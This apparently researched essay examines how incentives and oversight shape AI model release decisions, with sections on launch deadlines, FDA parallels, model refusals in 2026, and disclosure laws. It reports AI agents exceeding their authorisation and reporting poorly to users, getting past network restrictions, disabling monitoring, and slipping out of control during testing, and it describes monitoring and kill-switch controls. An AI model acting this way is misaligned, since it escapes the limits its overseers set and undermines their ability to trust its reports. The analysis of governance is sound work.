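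Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that Google's leaders, under pressure from ChatGPT, declared a "code red" in December 2022 and became more willing to take risks. Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, told her team that products might not need to meet the usual standard on every measure, and that a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch.

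In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended against releasing Google's chatbot, Bard. People familiar with the process said Gennai removed the recommendation from the reviewers' risk evaluation and played down the dangers, according to a New York Times report relayed in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). Google released Bard that month and called it an experiment.

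Gennai said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She also said reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. Google described the release as cautious, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

These accounts conflict over whether Gennai played down the risks, but her reply is consistent with her having removed the recommendation. A company can reasonably ask reviewers to describe risks and leave the decision to others. But leaders lose useful information if they read a list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it would have refused approval.

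### Testing time in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). The latest model at the time was o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). OpenAI said safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tests and its testing of nearly final models.

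The number of days spent on testing is an imperfect measure of how thorough it is. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and staff can test early versions during training. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that by November 2026 companies were investing in tests for use throughout development. A short final check may be enough if the finished model closely resembles versions staff have already tested. It is less reassuring if late training has changed the model, or if people need to investigate an unexpected result.

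Deadlines can also make tests dangerous. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reported in September 2026 that two employees had emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and added no new security measures.

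An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security practices faster. The emails are good evidence that a release date influenced how OpenAI ran its tests. They don't show that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, or that the date influenced whoever later approved a release.

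David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October. He wrote in an essay that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. The essay was about the company's culture more than any particular approval. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

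His resignation revived an argument about releasing models early to learn from their use. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that Miles Brundage, who once supported this approach, now objects to releasing models with flaws that staff already know about, because this speeds up the launch without teaching anyone much. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that early releases had been a great success, and that if models are becoming too dangerous, people will have learned this from releasing them. An approver could ask what the company expects to learn from a release that it could not learn from another month of testing.

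### Deadlines in drug regulation

Drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide statistical evidence on deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees and the FDA aims to review each application within a set time. At first, the target was 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for priority drugs.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that FDA drug approvals clustered just before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

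Few drugs leave the market, so the estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first result was 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, the main estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline, with a range from under 3% to 36%.

FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used more detailed data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, describes the link only as a potential one.

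The 2008 study's comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which makes it less likely that difficult drugs explain the pattern. If difficult drugs both took longer to review and caused more problems later, the drugs approved after the deadline should be among the worst. If the deadlines did cause the problems, they did so even though FDA reviewers don't own the drugs they approve or share in the profits.

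The comparison with AI is imperfect because an FDA reviewer can meet the deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence, whereas an AI company meets its launch date only by releasing the model. A launch date therefore probably creates more pressure to approve, but an AI company sets its own dates and can change them.

### Money and drug committees

Outside experts advise the FDA on many drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members without financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company's product. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company. It was about 84% for members who sat on that company's advisory board but not on a competitor's.

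Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such bias, perhaps because they had no reason to favour one firm. But experts might also choose to advise companies whose products they already believe in, in which case the tie did not cause the vote.

Such ties may rarely change a committee's decision. If two members of a 12-person committee each have a 63% chance of voting yes instead of 52%, the expected number of yes votes rises by only 0.22. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the majority at any meeting. This is less reassuring about Anthropic, where two executives approve a Risk Report and no other votes can outweigh theirs.

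Money can also influence committee members who receive none of it themselves. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines committee members who speak for the public, some of whom are active in patient groups that drug companies fund. The FDA has focused less on these ties than on payments to scientists, though a representative may fear that her organisation will lose its funding because of her vote.

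### How money reaches an approver who holds no shares

Similarly, a director of an AI company may own no shares but care about something that depends on the company's income. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Most customers pay based on how much they use the models. Five customers provide about a quarter of revenue, and Anthropic warned investors that large customers could reduce their spending or stop.

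Anthropic's revenue depends on keeping its models competitive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and attributes part of the slower growth to models that compared less well with competitors'. If a new model would raise revenue at that level by 5%, delaying it for three months would cost about $840 million in revenue.

Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, by the same account. A director with no shares might approve a release because she worries that the company won't otherwise be able to pay for that capacity. Once executives have budgeted for income from a launch, refusing the launch looks like a loss, even if the company never had that income.

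Employees' shares can influence approvers too, because directors need the staff to stay. According to the same commentary's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). If so, the trustees have a reason to consider what would upset employees who hold shares.

People with shares in an AI company do not always favour a release. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving advanced AI. In November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits above safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Both companies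 said they might slow releases.

A share offering adds another deadline. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a pay policy that took effect with the listing and gives outside directors $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, another $325,000 in shares. A 1% fall in the share price would cost a director only $3,250 of one year's award, and a loss that small is unlikely to influence someone like Vas Narasimhan, who also runs a large drug company.

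Executives had more at stake. Financial Express reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei each had 1,717,000 stock units that could vest only if the registration for the offering took effect. The units were due to vest in quarterly instalments from February 2026. If the instalments were equal, each of them had about 429,000 units awaiting the November listing, worth about $36 million at the offer price. For a few months, Dario Amodei had a reason to avoid anything that might delay the offering. But a dangerous release could have delayed it as easily as a cancelled one, and his existing shares were worth hundreds of times as much as the units awaiting the listing.

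The evidence shows that these incentives exist, but not that they changed an approval:

| Possible influence | What the 2026 record shows | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Anthropic earns more when people use its models more | Approvers counted this income when they judged risks |
| Share offering | Some of the Amodeis' stock units depended on it | It influenced a Risk Report or a release |
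| Directors' pay | Outside directors will receive shares | The shares will make them more willing to approve |
| Launch dates | OpenAI executives reportedly cited one when staff asked for better monitoring | A date decided the final approval of a model |

### Reasons for refusing

Personal motives can also lead an approver to refuse a model that she should release. The model in the earlier example would bring $60 million of benefit and has a 1% chance of causing $4 billion of damage, so releasing it is worth $20 million on the merits. Suppose a director would be blamed for an attack, and avoiding that blame matters to her as much as $3 billion. A 1% chance of blame then matters to her as much as $30 million, which is more than the $20 million gain, so she refuses. She would approve the release if nobody could blame her, so her refusal fails the removal test.

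An approver is unlikely to be blamed for the benefits that users miss. Critics of drug regulation have long made this point. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a polemic against slow approvals, cites Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that stricter American rules slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. It also compares the usual standard for pancreatic cancer drugs, which allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, with an analysis that also weighs the harm of withholding one that works. That analysis would allow a chance of between 23.9% and 27.8%.

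These figures can't be transferred to AI. A dying patient with no other treatment loses far more by waiting than most chatbot users would, and a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it. But the argument shows that refusing approval isn't automatically the safe choice.

Fear of lawsuits can improve a decision or distort it. If the company would have to pay for the full $4 billion of damage, an executive who worries about liability is weighing nearly the same harm as one who worries about the victims. But if courts mainly punish companies that ignored written warnings, the executive might discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. And if a harmful release could lead to a lawsuit but a harmful delay could not, liability gives the executive a reason to wait too long.

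A company may also want to look responsible. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that both companies could win public favour and shape the rules that would later apply to them by appearing cautious before their planned share offerings and the US midterm elections. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training.

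A pause that costs a company money is better evidence of concern than a speech, but it can still have several motives. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, might have reassured regulators and investors even if the model's behaviour was the only reason for it. A refusal can bring good publicity and still be right. The removal test is only whether the company would have refused without the publicity.

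Scarce computing capacity is a less visible motive for delaying a release. Suppose a company needs 40,000 chips to serve a new model and has only 25,000. It may sensibly wait until it has more. But if it calls the delay a safety decision, outsiders will think the model is more dangerous than it is, and competitors may conclude that the company has stricter standards than it does. The company may also keep using the model internally. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

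### What might reduce the pressure

Approvers can decide which results would stop a release before they see any. Some evidence from medicine suggests that this kind of advance commitment makes a difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials on heart disease and related conditions, all funded by the same US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, two of 25 did. Registration meant researchers could no longer choose their main measure after seeing the results, though other changes, such as better standard treatments, could explain part of the fall.

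Such criteria should also state what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the example of 100 models, a rule that unclear models must wait would keep all 12 unsafe ones off the market until staff finished testing them. The rule gives less protection if a company can rewrite it just before a launch. Fortune reported that OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in the same week that it released o3, in April 2025. The update removed persuasion from the list of dangers that the company would assess.

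A company could also avoid the embarrassment of missing a launch date by announcing it only after approval, but business partners and engineers need some idea of when to be ready. A more practical rule might guarantee approvers two weeks with the complete evidence. If tests finished five days late, the earliest launch date would then move by five days. Similarly, the FDA can extend its deadline by three months if a company makes a major addition to its application. A tested fallback model, like the one OpenAI prepared for GPT-4o, would also let approvers refuse the new model without cancelling the launch.

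Pay is harder to change. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper asked loan officers at Indian banks to judge real past applications under different bonus schemes. When officers earned a bonus for each loan they approved, they lent less carefully and rated the risks more favourably. This suggests that a company should not pay launch bonuses to the staff who assess its models. At Anthropic, though, the top executives' published pay is mostly shares and options, which a rule about launch bonuses would not affect.

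These habits can return, as they did at NASA. After Challenger, the agency created a safety office that reported directly to its head, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart as it returned to Earth. Investigators found that managers had again been under pressure to keep to a schedule, and that engineers worried about damage to the wing had again been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

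## Have approvers refused, and how could an outsider tell?

AI companies held back several powerful models and training runs in 2026. Outsiders usually know the company's stated reason but seldom know who made the decision or whether the board was involved.

### What companies held back in 2026

The clearest refusal came from OpenAI, which announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping to what a model is authorised to do and persisting when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

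*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as a delay and reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This suggests that staff gave a warning and someone senior acted on it, but neither report identifies who decided. Jain explained the decision in public but may not have made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive would normally decide, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have stepped in.

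In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, called the decision to stop training a good one. Her praise carries some weight because she has more reason than most to doubt the company. She also questioned whether the public could trust any developer to weigh risks properly with a competitor close behind.

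OpenAI's stated reasons would justify the refusal, but an approver who cared only about sales might also have refused, because customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly. The refusal would be stronger evidence of an independent check if the model had suited customers and endangered only other people.

Earlier in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions. Selected organisations received it first, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Vetted security specialists can use more of its abilities through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. The restrictions are partly a refusal, because someone decided against a wider release. Outsiders don't know whether the SSC asked for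 the restrictions or was only told about them.

Anthropic had made a similar choice in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners but held it back from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's usual procedure leaves such decisions to executives, who tell the board afterwards. If executives decide to hold a model back, directors have no release to block.

In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to mention the delay. It isn't public who at Meta decided to delay the model.

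Companies also stopped work on models that were far from release. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 20 September, it paused again after an agent in a training exercise got through the network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

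OpenAI later said that it chose this pause without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable standards, and that it lost ground to them as a result. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

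| What the company held back | Stated reason | Who decided | Part played by the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted release | Hacking ability | Executives, under the usual procedure | Not public |
| OpenAI's largest training run, paused in August | Safeguards needed strengthening | Not public | Not public |
| GPT-6 Astra, restricted release | Hacking ability | Chief executive, under the usual procedure | Not public |
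| Meta's Muse model, delayed | Safety and security | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's most capable models, training paused in September | An agent got past network restrictions | Not public | Not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, not released | Exceeding its authorisation and reporting poorly to users | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's new models, training delayed six weeks | Unrelated to incidents | Not public | Not public |

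These cases show that AI companies sometimes say no, even when doing so is expensive. They are weaker evidence about boards, since executives may have made all of these decisions without pressure from directors.

The list also includes only refusals that became public. The Wall Street Journal reported the GPT-6.1 Astra decision before OpenAI explained it, and a company may never mention a refusal that journalists don't discover. Companies have more reason to publicise refusals that make them look careful than those in which a committee had to overrule the chief executive.

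### What the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has disclosed

In November 2025, a reporter asked Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He did say the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

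The chair's silence didn't imply that the answer was no. If he answered whenever the truth was flattering, people could infer that it was unflattering whenever he declined, so he has to decline every time to keep the record confidential.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter. But he thought the new commitments could "just be the words on paper", and said nobody knew yet.

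Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, which is partial evidence that approvers have refused. A committee that exists only for show would be unlikely to do this even once. But the committee may only have had the power to request a delay, not to order one. If so, the important fact is whether OpenAI waited until the safeguards were in place. If it released either model on the planned date anyway, the testimony would be evidence that the committee's members were sincere but had little power.

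The public learned this from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, in which the company's safety processes also came up. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* describes jurors watching recorded testimony from two former directors who had raised concerns about those processes. Lawyers ask witnesses the questions that help their side win, so a trial can leave large parts of the record unknown.

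### What a run of approvals can show

Suppose outsiders know only that a committee has approved 20 releases in a row. If the committee refuses a share *r* of cases, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is (1 − *r*)²⁰.

| Kind of committee | Share of cases refused | Chance of 20 approvals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 0% | 100% |
| Real check, and staff withdraw weak cases first | 1% | 82% |
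| Real check | 5% | 36% |

An unbroken run of approvals does not show that a committee's review is a formality, because a real check would often produce one too. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that the committee never refuses and that it refuses 5% of cases. After 20 approvals in a row, she should put the chance that it never refuses at about 74%. If the alternative is a committee that refuses 1% of cases, the same 20 approvals should raise her estimate only from 50% to 55%.

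A long enough run of approvals would eventually show that a committee rarely refuses. A committee that refuses 5% of cases would have less than a 5% chance of approving 59 in a row. For a committee that refuses 1%, the run would have to reach 299. At Anthropic's May 2026 pace of one release every month and a half, 59 releases would take about seven years and 299 about 37, but neither company has kept the same procedures for even two years.

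Secrecy further weakens the inference. If a committee refuses 5% of cases but outsiders hear about only a third of its refusals, they have a 71% chance of hearing about none in 20 decisions. The decisions may also be related. If ten of the 20 releases were small updates to a model the committee had already examined, their approval is little evidence of how it would treat a dangerous release.

A committee with a low refusal rate can protect the public better than one with a higher rate. Suppose two companies each develop 100 models, of which ten are unsafe. At the first, staff know that the committee is strict, so they withdraw nine of the unsafe models themselves. The committee reviews the remaining 91 and refuses the last unsafe one, so its refusal rate is about 1% and no unsafe models are released. At the second company, staff submit all 100. The committee refuses five unsafe models and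 misses the other five, so its refusal rate is 5% and five unsafe models are released.

A committee shouldn't get credit for withdrawals that may never have happened. Executives who explain a lack of refusals by saying that staff remove weak cases early could support this by showing which plans staff withdrew, and when. Without that evidence, the explanation would fit any committee with no refusals, including one that never reads the reports.

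An outsider who knows of no refusals should be a little more suspicious of a committee and look for other evidence. One confirmed refusal would show that the committee doesn't always say yes, but not that it can refuse something the chief executive badly wants.

### Four tests for a power to say no

*Who Can Say No?* proposes what that other evidence should look like. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to state publicly who can stop a system, and they set four requirements for a useful answer:

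- A named person who owned the decision, since a committee or a job title can't be asked about it afterwards.
- The date when the arrangement came into force or will do so.
- A number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened.

An outsider has good reason to prefer the statement "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process, because a company can quickly write an impressive procedure but would have to lie to invent a history of using it.

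OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra meets the last requirement because the company stopped the release. It announced the decision on a known date but did not name the person who made it. It also gave no figures on how often the model exceeded its authorisation or how far it fell short of the required standard.

The SSC does better on these tests than its secrecy suggests. Its chair is publicly known, it has had the power to delay releases since September 2024, and the chair's testimony put the number of requests at two. The most valuable missing fact is what OpenAI did after each request.

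Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which depends on people who have the authority and time to use that ability. OpenAI has published more about technical control. According to 日本時事新聞, the company has built a central "Control Room" that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch.

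On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the task two and a half hours after that. They may have needed the time to understand what was happening. Still, a switch that works in 35 seconds does little good until people decide to use it, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show who may give the order or who can cancel it.

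### Counting decisions that changed

Frequent stops can mean that a reviewer is alert or that staff keep submitting bad plans, so the number of stops is a poor measure by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more informative to count decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed.

For example, executives might propose releasing a model to everyone. A reviewer objects that its hacking safeguards fail too often, and the executives limit the release to vetted specialists until engineers fix them. The final vote is yes, so a list of refusals would omit the case, even though the objection protected the public. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra may have come about this way, or they may have been planned from the start, in which case no objection led to them.

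Changes are also more useful statistically than refusals because they should happen more often. If a real check changes a quarter of the plans it sees, the chance that it changes none of 20 is about 0.3%. A committee that had never refused in 20 cases might still be effective, but one that had never changed anything either would almost certainly be weaker than a check that changes a quarter of plans. The Israeli board minutes described earlier show the same pattern, with directors rarely disagreeing with the chief executive but taking some active step in most meetings.

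To count changes, a company has to record its plan both before and after the challenge. The paper proposes a decision record with five parts: who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The company would write the record before acting, because readers couldn't tell whether objections written down later were raised in time to matter.

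OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation before they continue frontier training. This documentation would partly provide such records, but developers could explain in it why the remaining risk is acceptable without mentioning that a researcher disagreed or that managers first proposed something riskier. A record of changes would also need to include any such disagreements and earlier proposals.

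Staff could inflate a count of changes, as they could a count of stops. They might submit a plan with an obvious flaw for the committee to remove. A short public reason for each change would make this harder, because readers could see whether the committee had changed the model's safeguards or only the wording of a report.

Small interventions don't prove that an approver would use its strongest power when necessary. The Swiss financial regulator had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI committee that has made many useful changes could still fail the first time it has to cancel a launch the company depends on.

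### The case for keeping refusals confidential

A committee has good reasons not to publish everything it does. Members may speak more freely if nobody outside will read their words. A director with a vague worry about a model might keep it to herself if a mistaken warning could appear in a newspaper. Junior staff risk even more by contradicting the people who decide their promotions.

Confidentiality can also make a decision more independent. If nobody outside will hear of a refusal, the approver can't refuse just to look responsible, and she has less reason to approve merely to avoid headlines about a delay. But executives can ignore a private request more easily than a public one.

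Security is a stronger reason for withholding details. If a committee stopped a model because it could reliably break into hospital computers, and the company published that reason, criminals would learn which attacks to try with other models. The committee could say that it had stopped one release on cybersecurity grounds without telling them much. At a company with only two major launches a year, though, outsiders could guess from even a bare number which model the committee had stopped. Publishing a yearly total after the company has released or dropped the models would reduce that problem.

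Legal exposure is probably the reason that worries company lawyers most, because what a company publishes about its problems can be used as evidence against it. In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and alleged that the company had misled the public about its safeguards. He is asking a court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky. According to the Associated Press, his complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring and a later research paper reporting that more capable models are harder to supervise.

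A record showing that the SSC had asked for a delay and executives had refused would be even more useful to such a plaintiff. Executives who expect this might ask the committee to raise its concerns by phone. That would weaken the committee's influence as well as its record, because spoken objections are easier to forget.

Silence also has legal consequences. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and he treats this lack of openness as one more reason to act. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and had published detailed technical and independent reports about the attack.

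Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a compromise in which an independent supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary of who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would be public. The company could keep sensitive content secret, but not the fact that a record exists. They also want any later review to judge the decision rather than its outcome, so that the record could be used to defend a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Courts wouldn't be bound by that rule, so companies may still want a law that protects honest records before they agree to keep them.

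OpenAI could extend its procedure for publishing safeguard failures to cover refused and delayed releases. Any employee may propose that the company publish an incident in which a safeguard failed, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides, 日本時事新聞 reports. Leadership appoints the SAG's members, so someone else would have to settle disagreements about publishing cases in which leadership had rejected the group's advice.

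### What the law makes visible

Outsiders can learn much more from laws on advanced AI about a company's procedures than about how it used them in a particular case. The main American example, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), requires large developers to publish their risk management protocols, as CIO Dive notes. The protocols must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules.

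When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. These let an outsider see what evidence existed at the time of approval. But the company doesn't have to say why the approver found the remaining risk acceptable, who objected, or whether the board discussed it.

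The Act also makes approvals much more visible than refusals, because developers must publish a report when they release a model but not when a committee stops one. Developers send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These might mention a model that the company never released, but the office doesn't publish them.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can compare that justification with the developer's later conduct, though it would not have proved why Anthropic changed its weapons threshold two days before a release. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, so executives who published a reason they knew to be false would take a legal risk. They could still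 publish a true reason and leave out the one that decided the matter.

Employees may see more than the public does. Under SB 53, large developers must give staff who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with directors at least every three months. This helps directors who would otherwise hear only from management, but a warning can reach them weeks after a model is released.

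New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office may become good at asking why a company approved a model, but most of what the Act requires developers to publish is procedure, as in California.

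The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the fullest explanation of a developer's reasons. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must justify in detail why the developer accepts the risk, state what would make that justification fail, and describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' views affected the decision.

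The AI Office can therefore compare a company's reasons with what happens next. If a company accepted a risk on the grounds that its monitoring catches nearly all misuse, and the monitoring then fails, officials can ask why the model is still on the market. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update these reports for its most capable models. The public usually sees at most a summary. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

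| Rule | Shows the procedure | Shows reasons for an approval | Shows refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To the public | No, though changes to a framework need a published justification | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | To the public | Mostly not | No |
| EU code of practice | Mainly to the AI Office | To the AI Office | Not if the company never offers the model in the EU |

Independent audits can provide information that disclosure can't, because an auditor may look at internal records. Under Illinois' SB 315 or any other law, an audit's value depends on what the auditor has to compare. An auditor who checks only that a committee met before each launch can certify a committee that never reads its papers. The auditor could instead compare the first version of each plan with the version the company carried out, count how many decisions changed, and check whether the committee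 objected before the changes were made.

In late 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom. If the level were public, outsiders would know when a company had to decide, and a long gap between reaching the level and passing it would suggest that someone had refused approval. But OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's because the company calculates them with internal code.

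Lawsuits and investigations have so far revealed facts that none of these disclosure rules required companies to publish. One example is Kolter's testimony about the two requests. Another comes from the California Attorney General's complaint, according to which OpenAI told him it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A law could require much simpler disclosures than a trial does, such as a yearly count of the releases that each developer refused, delayed or restricted after someone objected.
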